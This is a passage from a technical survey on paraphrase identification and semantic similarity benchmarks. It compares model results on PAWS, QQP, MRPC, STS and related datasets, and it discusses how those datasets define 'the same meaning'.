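| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 37.9 → 52.3 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 | 26.9 → 48.1 |
| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 | 26.3 → 51.1 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 | 32.4 → 77.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 | 35.1 → 83.1 |

The bag-of-words model and the BiLSTM are sentence encoders whose embeddings are compared by cosine similarity. BERT, DecAtt and DIIN are pair classifiers, and the last two compare the sentences word by word.

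An accuracy of 33% is roughly what a model gets by answering "yes" to every pair. Recall figures that Peng and colleagues later published for the same test imply that 191 of the 677 pairs (28%) are paraphrases, so always answering "yes" scores 28% and always answering "no" scores 72%. Compared with that 72% baseline, only DIIN and BERT did well after training on PAWS. The accuracies of ESIM and DecAtt rose by about 30 points but stayed below 72%, although their AUC-PR shows that they learned to rank the pairs better.

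A badly placed threshold can't be the main cause of the initial failure either, because BERT's AUC-PR, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, was also low. BERT scored only 35 before any PAWS training, and a random ranking would score about 28.

BERT's main problem was a lack of relevant training data. Adding 6,000 PAWS pairs raised its AUC-PR on PAWS from about 30 to 74, and the score was still rising at 12,000 pairs, while its accuracy on QQP stayed at 90.5%. The bag-of-words model was unable to learn the task, and PAWS training barely changed its scores, even though it uses pairs of adjacent words, which carry a little information about word order.

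DecAtt gives the clearest evidence that a model's ability matters too. It matches words between the sentences but ignores their order, and after training it scored 57.1% on the Wikipedia part, barely above the 55.8% from always answering "no". When Zhang and colleagues replaced its word vectors with ones that depend on the rest of the sentence, accuracy rose to 68.6% on the same data. Size seems to matter less, since DIIN scored 88.6% on this part with 590,000 parameters, while BERT scored 90.4% with more than 100 million.

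BERT and DIIN may have learned patterns specific to PAWS rather than a general sensitivity to word order. Part of what they learned carried over between sources. Without training on any PAWS pairs, DIIN had an AUC-PR of 46.0 on the Wikipedia part. Training on the Quora part raised this to 70.5, about half of the gain from training on the Wikipedia part itself, which raised it to 92.9. But the same program made the swaps in both parts, so this transfer is only limited evidence of a general sensitivity to word order.

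PAWS training can also create a new shortcut. About 8% of the training pairs consist of two identical sentences, because annotators sometimes "corrected" a swap back into the original. Zhang and colleagues kept these pairs in training because models otherwise learned to give identical sentences low similarity scores. (A later section covers how PAWS-trained models do on other datasets.)

### Removing the shortcut without PAWS pairs

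If QQP contains pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut, a model could learn more from those. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, found such pairs without specifying the shortcut in advance. They made five passes through QQP to train a simple model that averages each question's word vectors. They called a pair "forgettable" if the model classified it correctly and later got it wrong, or never got it right.

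This selected 71,116 of 384,348 training pairs. In QQP as a whole, the average Jaccard overlap is 0.51 for duplicates and 0.34 for non-duplicates. Among the forgettable pairs it is 0.48 and 0.49, so overlap no longer indicates the label. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues then trained larger models on all of QQP, followed by three more passes through the forgettable pairs alone. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after this extra training:

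| Model | QQP | PAWS (Quora part) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.9 → 89.0 | 34.5 → 48.8 |
| BERT-large | 91.2 → 88.3 | 36.0 → 54.4 |
| XLNet-base | 90.9 → 88.2 | 37.1 → 55.2 |
| XLNet-large | 89.2 → 87.8 | 48.4 → 65.2 |

The method did better than confidence regularization, an earlier technique that makes a model less certain about pairs a simple model can solve from surface features. Confidence regularization raised BERT-base's score from 34.3% to 39.8%, with a similar loss on QQP.

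These gains are hard to interpret, because every accuracy in the table is below the 72% a model would get by always answering "no". A model could improve this much just by answering "no" more often. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found something like this on HANS, a similar test for entailment, where BERT could already separate the two classes, but only with a very high threshold. The extra training moved the best threshold to the usual 0.5. They report no threshold-free measure for PAWS, so it is unclear how much the models learned about word order.

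The drop in QQP performance may be partly due to wrong labels in the dataset. A mislabeled pair is hard to learn, so it is likely to be forgettable, and extra training on forgettable pairs repeats the error. For BERT-base, training on 12,000 PAWS pairs worked much better than training on 71,116 forgettable ones and did not reduce performance on QQP.

### Sentence encoders on PAWS

To pass this test, an encoder must give "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" clearly different vectors.

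Peng and colleagues tested three encoders by cosine similarity without training on PAWS, though they chose the similarity threshold using PAWS data. On the Quora part, BERT's averaged vectors scored 73.0%, Sentence-BERT 74.7% and SimCSE 75.5%, all within four points of the score for always answering "no". On the Wikipedia part, the encoders scored between 56.8% and 62.6%, compared with 55.8% for always answering "no".

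The F1 scores for Wikipedia, all between 61 and 62, are just as uninformative, since always answering "yes" scores 61.3. At the threshold with the best F1 on the development data, BERT identified 0.09% of the non-paraphrases and SimCSE 0.27%.

Peng and colleagues then compared the sentences piece by piece. Their program finds each verb and the phrases that belong to it. "James ate some cheese whilst thinking about the play" gives pieces such as "James ate", "ate some cheese" and "James thinking". Without changing the encoder, the program averages its word vectors within each piece. It then matches the pieces of the two sentences so that their total cosine similarity is as high as possible, and takes the average similarity of the matches as the score.

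| Encoder | Quora part, accuracy (%) | Wikipedia part, accuracy (%) | Wikipedia non-paraphrases found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.0 → 75.2 | 56.8 → 62.6 | 0.1 → 26.0 |
| Sentence-BERT | 74.7 → 77.7 | 60.6 → 64.5 | 9.1 → 29.5 |
| SimCSE | 75.5 → 79.2 | 62.6 → 66.0 | 0.3 → 52.3 |

The improvement suggests that the word vectors contain some information about who did what, but that this information has little effect on the cosine between whole sentences. Part of the improvement comes from the separate software that finds the verbs and their phrases. On Wikipedia, however, matching single words instead of phrases worked almost as well (64.2% for Sentence-BERT), so much of the gain there comes from comparing small pieces of the sentences rather than from grammatical structure.

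Context can make the vectors for different phrases similar. For example, the vectors for "Harris announced" in "Harris announced on twitter that he will quit" are close to those for "James announced" in an otherwise identical sentence. When Peng and colleagues re-encoded the matched phrases without the surrounding sentence, Sentence-BERT identified 64.4% of the Wikipedia non-paraphrases, up from 29.5%.

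Training can also teach an encoder to make these distinctions in a single vector. Zhang and colleagues trained a BiLSTM encoder on the labeled pairs in the Wikipedia part, where it reached 71.1%. It reached 80.8% when they first trained it on another 656,000 pairs, which a program had labeled by assuming that every swap changes the meaning and no back-translation does. The bag-of-words encoder scored about 56% with or without the extra pairs.

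### Recent encoders and language models

Many newer results use *PAWS-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), for which professional translators put 4,000 Wikipedia sentence pairs into French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The translators saw each sentence on its own, and the pairs kept their English labels. A multilingual BERT trained as a pair classifier on all seven languages scored 93.8% in English and between 83.1% and 90.8% in the others. It got 32 of the 2,000 English test pairs wrong in every language. Yang and colleagues found that most of these were hard or highly ambiguous and some had wrong labels, so even a perfect model would not reach 100%.

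Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, tested 19 off-the-shelf encoders on PAWS-X pairs chosen so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had the same average overlap. The measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase, so chance is 0.5. For comparison, Deng also gave language models both sentences in one input and trained a linear classifier on the internal vector of the last word fragment. These are the results for English:

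| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf encoders, cosine similarity | 0.55–0.70 |
| Encoders trained on PAWS | 0.87–0.93 |
| Small pair classifier (MiniLM) trained on PAWS | 0.91 |
| BGE rerankers (pair classifiers for search results) | 0.89–0.94 |
| Jina and MS MARCO rerankers | 0.55–0.64 |
| Language models with both sentences in one input, plus a linear classifier | 0.90–0.96 |

The last row covers Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. When Deng replaced the second sentence with an unrelated one, the AUC fell to about 0.5, so the classifier was using the relation between the sentences. The rerankers show that processing both sentences together is not enough. The Jina and MS MARCO models were trained to judge whether a passage is relevant to a search, and swapping two names in a passage doesn't change its topic.

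Deng concludes that models compute sameness of meaning from a pair of sentences, and that it is not a property of separately encoded vectors. This holds for the off-the-shelf encoders, but one piece of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Deng trained a linear classifier on the two concatenated sentence vectors, and it scored close to chance. Such a classifier adds a score for the first sentence to a score for the second, so it cannot compare them, whatever the vectors contain.

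The trained encoders are also evidence against a strong version of the claim. After training on the same data, MiniLM reached 0.87 as an encoder and 0.91 as a pair classifier. **Most of the failure of off-the-shelf encoders on PAWS therefore comes from what they were trained to do, and only a small part from having to put each sentence into one vector.** The training also lowered the encoders' STS-B correlation from about 0.88 to 0.61.

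Some encoders do better than Deng's range suggests. *Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025) reports results for seven encoders on MTEB's Chinese tasks, which treat PAWS-X as an STS dataset and score it by Spearman's correlation. Because PAWS-X has only two labels, even a perfect encoder cannot reach 100. If p is the share of paraphrases and the encoder gives no tied scores, the correlation depends on AUC in this way:

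$$\rho = \sqrt{12\,p(1-p)}\,\left(\text{AUC} - 0.5\right)$$

With p = 0.45, the maximum is 0.86. The formula also allows an estimate of the AUC behind each score:

| Encoder | Chinese STS-B | Chinese PAWS-X | Estimated PAWS-X AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 84.8 | 16.8 | 0.60 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 83.9 | 54.1 | 0.81 |
| xiaobu-embedding-v2 | 82.1 | 47.4 | 0.78 |
| Conan-embedding-v1 | 81.2 | 46.6 | 0.77 |
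| Conan-embedding-v2 | 81.2 | 45.2 | 0.76 |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 80.9 | 30.6 | 0.68 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 79.4 | 42.5 | 0.75 |

Of the seven encoders, the one with the best STS-B score has the worst PAWS-X score. Their scores are within 5.4 points of one another on STS-B but spread over 37 points on PAWS-X, so STS-B does not measure a large difference in how well they handle rearranged sentences.

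For e5-mistral, the estimate of 0.60 is close to the 0.61 that Deng measured in English. Other encoders score higher, possibly because the Chinese test does not equalize word overlap and translating the two sentences separately may have added differences in wording. Some developers may also have trained on PAWS-X, which is public. *BidirLM* (2026) fine-tunes multilingual encoders on PAWS-X before testing them, so its scores measure what the encoders can learn rather than what their vectors already contain.

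Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, asked a language model, Llama 3 Instruct 8B, directly whether PAWS-X pairs were paraphrases. It got 45% wrong, no better than always answering "no". Asking instead whether the sentences were "expressing the same content" reduced the error rate to 38%, and adding examples to that prompt reduced it to 33%. A much smaller pair classifier trained on PAWS got 15% wrong.

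Deng's results show that not all models have this weakness. The yes/no answers of Qwen2.5 base models had an AUC of 0.92 with 3 billion parameters and 0.99 with 32 billion. Llama 3 8B scored only 0.61, even though the linear classifier on its internal vectors reached 0.90, so the vectors contained information that the model's answers did not reflect. Qwen2.5 may have had PAWS pairs in its training data, which would inflate its score.

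### Changing the words instead of their order

PAWS pairs share nearly all their words, which is rare in ordinary text. In *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification*, Shi and Huang (2019) tested whether shared words also mislead models when the rest of the sentences differ. For non-duplicates, they took two unrelated questions, such as one about recovering a Gmail account and one about school software, and put the same new words into both. For duplicates, they replaced shared words with the same new words in each question, changing "purpose of life" to "measure of value" in both questions of one pair.

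On these modified QQP pairs, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 24.1%, with 14.8% on non-duplicates and 33.4% on duplicates. This is a worst case, because a search program chose the replacement words most likely to make BERT fail. Some of the labels had also become doubtful. Crowd workers agreed with 79% of the labels in a sample of modified pairs that BERT got wrong, compared with 92% for original pairs. When Shi and Huang added modified pairs to BERT's training, its accuracy on such pairs rose to 66.0%.

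The Adversarial Paraphrasing Task is the reverse of PAWS, since it asks for sentences that mean the same but look as different as possible. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, defined sameness as bidirectional entailment and used an entailment model to check it. They measured resemblance with BLEURT, a learned similarity score that usually lies between −2.2 and 1.1. Crowd workers rewrote a given sentence and earned, in dollars,

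$$\text{reward} = \frac{m}{(1 + e^{5b})^2}$$

where b is the BLEURT score and m is 1 if each sentence entails the other and 0 if not. A valid paraphrase with a BLEURT score of 0.5 earns less than a cent, one with a score of 0 earns 25 cents, and one with a score of −1 earns 99 cents. For example, "So, can we please get out of here?" and "So is it okay if we please go?" have a score of −0.06, worth about 34 cents.

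The task was hard for people. In 53% of 5,007 attempts, the two sentences entailed each other and had a BLEURT score of at most 0.5. Workers eventually succeeded for 75% of the sentences.

Nighojkar and Licato then tested RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, after training it on paraphrases from Twitter. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. The model scored 0.36 on the MRPC test set and 0.22 on the workers' pairs. Its F1 on the workers' pairs was 0.75, below the 0.78 from always answering "yes". Adding other worker-written pairs to its training data raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.44 on a held-out part of the set, and also adding machine-written pairs raised it to 0.53. As with PAWS, much of the weakness came from a lack of such examples in the training data.

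These scores are less reliable than PAWS scores because a model supplied the labels. The entailment model labeled "Break a leg!" and "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent, so a system that correctly rejects the pair is marked wrong. BLEURT is also an imperfect measure of resemblance. It scored "Treatment successful." and "The treatment was succesful." at −0.87, so this near-copy with a spelling mistake was worth about 97 cents.

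## Do the datasets agree on what counts as the same meaning?

The raters of MRPC, QQP, STS and PAWS used different standards for "the same meaning". This matters because what a model learns from one dataset will carry over to another only if the raters of both used the same standard. Their judgments differ on pairs like "Is there any difference between Pepsi and Coca-Cola?" and "Whats the difference between Pepsi and Coca-Cola?", from QQP, where the first question asks whether a difference exists and the second assumes that one does.

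| Dataset | What counts as the same | Answer | Verdict on the Pepsi questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | mostly bidirectional entailment, with some details missing or different | yes or no | probably yes |
| QQP | same intent, so one answer serves both questions | yes or no | no |
| STS | degree of equivalence | 0 to 5 | 3 or 4 |
| PAWS | same meaning, clear cases only | yes or no | possibly none |

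Only the QQP verdict comes from the data. The others are inferred by applying each dataset's rules to the pair. MRPC's raters judged whether two sentences mean the same "at a high level", so they would probably have ignored the difference. On the STS scale, the pair gets a 4 if the difference is an unimportant detail and a 3 if it is important. PAWS raters might have split three to two, and then the pair would not be in the dataset.

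QQP's standard is stricter than the other datasets' in some cases and looser in others. For example, the made-up questions "Is the museum open on Mondays?" and "Is the museum closed on Mondays?" ask for the same fact, and a list of opening hours answers both. They are duplicates by the test of intent, even though "open" and "closed" are opposites.

### Strict paraphrases and quasi-paraphrases

Linguists disagreed about paraphrase long before these datasets existed. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) contrast the strict logical definition, which requires exactly the same meaning, with the approximate equivalence that most linguists accept. One linguist they cite argues that any two forms differ in meaning, which would leave no strict paraphrases.

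Bhagat and Hovy call the looser kind quasi-paraphrases. If a school says its buses "seat 40 students", then "accommodate 40 students" is a paraphrase by almost any standard. "Cram in 40 students" adds a complaint, and "might accommodate 40 students" adds doubt, but both count as quasi-paraphrases.

They then list 25 kinds of rewording that produce quasi-paraphrases. To find out how common each kind is, they labeled the matching phrases in 30 pairs from MRPC and 30 from a collection in which several translators had translated the same text. They also applied each kind of change to new sentences and asked two annotators whether the results were paraphrases. Here are seven of the 25:

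| Change | Example | Share in MRPC (%) | Share in translations (%) | Accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External knowledge | "The government declared victory" / "Bush declared victory" | 32 | 6 | 95 |
| Function words | "Results of the competition" / "Results for the competition" | 30 | 37 | 85 |
| Synonym | "Google bought YouTube" / "Google acquired YouTube" | 19 | 37 | 95 |
| Implication | "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" / "Google bought YouTube" | 4 | 1 | 70 |
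| Tense | "Pat loved Chris" / "Pat loves Chris" | 1 | 4 | 70 |
| Active and passive | "Pat loves Chris" / "Chris is loved by Pat" | 1 | 1 | 85 |
| Operator and device | "The pilot took off" / "The plane took off" | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The acceptance rates are rough because each is based on only ten sentence pairs, judged by two annotators whose agreement (kappa) was 0.66. That may be why changing active to passive, which Bhagat and Hovy say often preserves meaning most strictly, scored lower than paraphrasing that relies on external knowledge.

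The shares also come from small samples, but the gap for external knowledge is large. Nearly a third of the rewordings in MRPC keep the same meaning only for a reader who knows a fact that neither sentence states, such as who led the government. Reporters choose their own descriptions of the people in a story, while translators all start from the same text. An encoder's MRPC score therefore depends partly on what it has learned about the news of the early 2000s.

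The talks example shows how loose the standard can be. Companies in talks often fail to agree, so "Google bought YouTube" could be false even when the sentence about the talks is true. The annotators still accepted 70% of such pairs.

What counts as a paraphrase also depends on its purpose. In *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature and found 25 paraphrasing tasks, including simplifying a text, disguising its author and adapting it for another country. In their example of adapting a text for another country, a pound of rice for about a dollar becomes half a kilo for about 1.50 euros. A shopper might accept that as the same information, but a strict rater wouldn't.

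Gohsen and colleagues also trained a classifier to assign each pair to one of five such tasks. It labeled 63% of PAWS pairs as simplification and 25% as compression, compared with 39% and 32% of MRPC pairs. They conclude that results from different paraphrase datasets may not be comparable. That is reasonable, but the percentages are weak support for it, because the classifier had to choose one of the five tasks for every pair. A PAWS sentence with two names swapped, for example, is no simpler than the original.

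### MRPC pairs with two labels

The 2012 STS task allows a comparison between the two kinds of rating, because its 1,500 pairs from MRPC have both the original yes/no label and a new score from 0 to 5. Agirre and colleagues planned to study how the two relate but left this for later work, and their paper gives no figures.

Even perfect consistency between the two groups of raters would not give a correlation of 1, since a yes/no label has only two values. Suppose that MRPC's label were just a cut-off at the middle of the STS scores. With evenly spread scores, the Pearson correlation between label and score would be

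$$r = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \approx 0.87$$

If the similarity scores were normally distributed and the yes/no labels came from splitting them at the middle, the correlation between scores and labels would be √(2/π), or about 0.80. A much lower correlation would mean that the two groups of annotators had judged the pairs differently, or that the cut-off was far from the middle.

The datasets probably disagree on some pairs. MRPC's raters judged pairs with dates and amounts of money hidden, and they accepted some as paraphrases even though the amounts differ. An STS rater who saw the amounts would be very unlikely to give such a pair a 5, the score for equivalent meaning.

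The written definitions suggest roughly where MRPC's cut-off lies. Dolan and Brockett list four sentences about the genome of the organism behind sudden oak death and say that any two would count as paraphrases. One names the disease and the American scientists, while another mentions only a pathogen that has killed tens of thousands of oaks in California. If the disease's name is important information, this pair fits the STS definition of 3, "roughly equivalent".

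The raters did reject a pair about a woman named Slough, where one sentence gives her age when she died and the other calls her the oldest living American at that time. These sentences also differ in an important detail, so the pair fits a 3. **MRPC's cut-off therefore seems to fall around 3 on the STS scale, well below the "completely equivalent" that a 5 requires.** This inference is based on a few examples and could be tested on the 1,500 double-labeled pairs.

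### How many highly similar pairs are paraphrases?

Michail and colleagues took 338 STS pairs with scores from 4 to 5 for PARAPHRASUS, their benchmark for paraphrase detection. A semantics expert and a student independently decided whether each pair was a paraphrase. The final count was 109 paraphrases, or 32%.

The two annotators agreed on 282 pairs (83%), with a kappa of 0.63. They settled most of the other 56 by discussion and counted the remaining 13 as non-paraphrases. Even if all 13 were counted as paraphrases, the share of paraphrases would be only 36%.

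A cut-off at exactly 5 doesn't reproduce their decisions either. Both annotators rejected some pairs that scored 5 and accepted some that scored lower, so their agreement with this cut-off was only moderate. A score of 5 on the STS scale is supposed to mean complete equivalence, but crowd workers and a semantics expert may not notice the same differences.

MRPC's two raters agreed almost exactly as well as the PARAPHRASUS annotators did. But MRPC's raters accepted "mostly" equivalent sentences, while the PARAPHRASUS annotators rejected two thirds of the pairs that crowd workers had placed between "mostly" and "completely" equivalent. Good agreement between the raters of one dataset is no evidence that the raters of another would agree with them.

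### One model, several standards

PARAPHRASUS combines ten datasets with 43,976 pairs. Three of them (PAWS-X, MRPC and the 338 STS pairs) contain both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. Five contain only non-paraphrases. Two of these five consist of pairs that scored 0 to 3 in STS-B and SICK. For the other three, Michail and colleagues took pairs labeled neutral or contradictory from inference datasets.

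The last two datasets contain only paraphrases. One has 167 pairs from guidelines for annotating meaning, in which experts had listed different ways to say the same thing. For example, they listed "The boy desires the girl to believe him" and a version with the noun "desire" and a passive verb. The other dataset has 600 pairs from news articles rewritten for different reading levels. These pairs are more varied but less exact.

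The overall score is an error rate. Michail and colleagues average the errors within each of the three groups, then average the three results, so that the large datasets don't dominate. They tested two models in 2024. One was XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, which they trained as a pair classifier on the English Wikipedia part of PAWS. The other was Llama 3 Instruct 8B, a small language model by today's standards, which they asked in three different ways whether two sentences match. The table gives errors in percent. The overall column also includes the three inference datasets, and the last two rows are calculated from the label counts:

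| System | PAWS-X | MRPC | STS 4–5 | STS 0–3 | SICK 0–3 | Experts' paraphrases | Reading levels | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on PAWS | 15.2 | 33.4 | 54.1 | 46.6 | 37.0 | 31.4 | 5.3 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3, "paraphrases" | 44.7 | 23.6 | 56.2 | 12.9 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3, "semantically equivalent" | 40.7 | 45.9 | 37.6 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 34.7 | 47.3 | 27.9 |
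| Llama 3, "expressing the same content" | 38.1 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 35.3 | 37.5 | 25.7 |
| Always "yes" | 56 | 33 | 68 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| Always "no" | 44 | 67 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 49 |

The classifier trained on PAWS misclassified 15% of the pairs in PAWS-X and 6% of the English ones. But it also labeled as paraphrases 47% of the STS pairs with scores of 3 or less, which differ in important information or have almost nothing in common. On MRPC it did no better than labeling every pair a paraphrase. A low error rate on PAWS-X therefore doesn't show that a model can reject ordinary non-paraphrases.

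This is probably because both sentences in a PAWS pair have nearly the same words, so few training pairs differ in both wording and meaning. Michail and colleagues tested this by replacing the second sentence in some PAWS non-paraphrases with a random one. Replacing it in a quarter of the non-paraphrases lowered the error on low-scoring STS pairs from 46.6% to 42.6%, but replacing it in half raised the error to 58.9%, and in three quarters to 85.3%.

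Michail and colleagues could not settle on an explanation. Once most of the non-paraphrases are about unrelated subjects, the model may be identifying them by subject alone and therefore accepting any two sentences on the same subject as paraphrases. Wrong labels in PAWS are probably not the main cause, because when Michail and colleagues retrained the classifier on labels from Llama 3, the overall error rose from 27.5% to between 34% and 46%.

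Llama 3 became much stricter when the prompt asked about "semantically equivalent" sentences instead of "paraphrases". Its error on the 338 high-scoring STS pairs fell from 56% to 38%, but its error on MRPC rose from 24% to 46%. The stricter wording fits the strict labels of the 338 pairs better than it fits MRPC's loose ones. A language model's score on either dataset therefore depends partly on how well the prompt matches the annotators' standard.

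Answering "no" to all 338 pairs would be wrong 32% of the time, and none of the systems did better. But some of Llama 3's errors had nothing to do with differing standards for what counts as the same meaning. With all three prompts, it rejected "The girl was saddened by the disaster" and "The disaster saddened the girl", which are equivalent on any definition. It also accepted a pair in which one sentence says a cover story is about how babies think and the other says it is about how infants make decisions.

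The results for Qwen2.5 on PAWS-X suggest that newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. But a better model cannot remove the conflict between the datasets' labels. Two sentences that differ in one notable detail may count as paraphrases in MRPC but not in PARAPHRASUS.

### Similar or merely related?

The standards diverge further for pairs that are clearly not paraphrases. Semantic relatedness covers any close connection in meaning, so "night" and "day" are closely related but not very similar. *SemRel2024* (2024), a collection of relatedness datasets in 13 languages, gives the example of "I caught a cold" and "I hope you feel better soon", which are very related but would get a low similarity score.

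The STS organizers wanted to measure similarity, but Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021), in *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, object that the scale mixes similarity with relatedness. A score of 1 means that two sentences are not equivalent but are on the same topic, which is a kind of relatedness. The lower part of the scale therefore ranks pairs mainly by topic and the upper part by equivalence. An encoder that recognizes topics well but is poor at noticing changes in meaning can still get much of the order right.

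SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), a dataset from 2014, gives each sentence pair a relatedness score and a separate label for entailment, contradiction or neither. Two sentences that contradict each other can be closely related, so an encoder that gives them similar vectors may be right by SICK's relatedness scores and wrong by STS's similarity scores. SICK is one of the seven datasets in the usual test of sentence encoders, so the average that researchers report combines results on six similarity datasets and one relatedness dataset.

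The terms are still not settled. *Advances and Challenges in Semantic Textual Similarity* (Kumar, Upadhye and Piedy, 2026) defines STS as the task of assessing "semantic relatedness". It also treats "Sarah and Michael cooked Italian and Mexican dishes" as equivalent to a sentence in which Sarah cooked the Italian dishes and Michael the Mexican ones. By the strict definition, the two sentences are not equivalent, because the first leaves open who cooked what.

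Abdalla and colleagues built STR-2022 to measure relatedness alone. It has 5,500 English sentence pairs from book reviews, tweets, image captions, Wikipedia and other sources, including 250 from STS. Crowd workers saw four pairs at a time and chose the most and least related, instead of rating each pair separately. If a worker chooses pair A as the most related and pair D as the least, that settles five of the six possible comparisons among pairs A, B, C and D, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

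Each sentence pair went through about 16 such judgments. Its score is

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{m - l}{n}\right)$$

where n is the number of judgments, m the number of times workers chose the pair as the most related, and l the number of times they chose it as the least related. A pair with 9 choices as the most related and 1 as the least, out of 16, scores ½(1 + 8/16) = 0.75. The method needs no definitions for the points on a scale, so workers never have to decide where "same topic" ends and "some details in common" begins.

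To test reliability, Abdalla and colleagues randomly split the judgments into two halves, calculated scores from each and correlated them. The average Spearman correlation over 1,000 splits was 0.84.

They then compared relatedness with the original similarity scores for the STS pairs, using 50 pairs from each one-point band:

| STS score | Spearman correlation with relatedness |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.25 |
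| 2 to 3 | 0.49 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.19 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.49 |

Abdalla and colleagues conclude that the two rankings differ considerably, but the figures are weaker evidence than they look. A narrow band of scores lowers any correlation, as it did in the Hard STS test, and with 50 pairs the standard error is about 0.14, so 0.19 could easily be chance. Similarity and relatedness probably agree much better across the full range of scores. The comparison does suggest that when two pairs are about equally similar, people often rank them differently by relatedness.

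STR-2022 also helps explain why sentence encoders depend more on shared nouns than on shared predicates. Abdalla and colleagues averaged the word vectors in each sentence and correlated the cosine similarities between sentences with human ratings of relatedness. The correlation was 0.60 when they used only nouns and similar words, and 0.32 when they used only verbs and similar words. People also seem to judge sentences as related mainly when they are about the same things. Relying on nouns is therefore reasonable for an encoder meant to capture relatedness, but it is a weakness if the encoder has to detect whether two sentences make the same claim.

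### Similar in what respect?

Some researchers doubt that sentence similarity has a definite meaning. In *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*, Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022) ask whether "Jack loves Jill" and "Mary loves chocolates" are similar, since both are about love, but one is about loving a person and the other about loving food. They cite the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued in 1972 that any two objects can be infinitely similar or dissimilar, depending on which properties one considers.

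Neelakantan and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that search and STS may use contradictory definitions, because a sentence and its negation can both be relevant to the same query although they are not similar. The argument is persuasive, although they had an interest in making it, since they offered it as a possible explanation for their own encoders' weak STS results.

One simple way to express the objection is to treat a similarity score as a weighted average over different respects:

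$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here, s is the similarity in one respect, from 0 to 5, and the weights w add up to 1. If the pair about Jack and Mary scores 5 for the feeling described and 0 for who feels it and toward what, a rater who gives the feeling a weight of 0.6 rates the pair 3, and one who gives it a weight of 0.2 rates the pair 1. Neither rater is wrong, since the instructions don't specify the weights.

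Raters nevertheless agree well. The workers for STR-2022 had only a short description of relatedness and a few examples, yet their rankings reached a reliability of 0.84. That would be very unlikely if each worker freely chose how much weight to give each aspect of similarity. People seem to share a default sense of which aspects matter when they compare two sentences without context.

But the researchers also helped produce that agreement. They told the workers that pairs with something specific in common tend to be more related than pairs that are only loosely on the same topic, which was a hint about the weights. Workers who got a check question wrong immediately saw the researchers' answer, and the project discarded all responses from anyone who scored below about 70% on these questions. The wide range of pairs also made agreement easier, because almost anyone can rank a paraphrase above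 a pair of random sentences.

Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, used the same kind of comparison for single words and images, asking 115 people which of two pairs was more similar. Twelve embedding models agreed only partly with people's choices. But the words were paired at random, so many questions probably offered two pairs of unrelated words and had no clear answer. Disagreement on such questions isn't necessarily a fault in the models.

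The objection and the reply can both be true. Raters can agree closely because, under one set of instructions, they give the same weight to each detail, and a different task can still need different weights. MRPC's raters effectively gave no weight to sums of money, because they couldn't see them, but a bank searching its records for duplicate payments would weigh them heavily.

In Conditional STS, a variant of the task, raters get two sentences and a condition, and judge similarity only in that respect. The sentences about Jack and Mary would score high under the condition "the feeling described" and low under "what they love". Stating the condition removes much of the ambiguity, although raters can still disagree about how similar the sentences are in that respect.

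An ordinary sentence encoder produces one fixed vector per sentence, so each pair of sentences has a single cosine similarity. The encoder therefore cannot place the same two sentences close together under one condition and far apart under another. To do that, it would have to take the condition as input along with the sentence and produce a new vector each time. A search system would then have to re-encode its whole collection for every new condition, losing much of the speed that makes encoders useful.

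## Does a high score show that an encoder notices negation and swapped roles?

The STS datasets contain some pairs that test this, and systems with high overall scores got them badly wrong. In the 2017 English task, people gave "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe" an average rating of 1.8 out of 5. Four of five leading systems scored the pair 4.6 or higher. Cer and colleagues list it among six difficult pairs:

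| Pair | People | DT Team | ECNU | BIT | FCICU | ITNLP-AiKF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a cook preparing food" / "A cook is making food" | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| "The man is in a deserted field" / "The man is outside in the field" | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| "A girl in water without goggles or a swimming cap" / "A girl in water, with goggles and swimming cap" | 3.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
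| The man, the dog and the canoe | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| "There is a young girl" / "There is a young boy with the woman" | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| "The kids are at the theater watching a movie" / "it is picture day for the boys" | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

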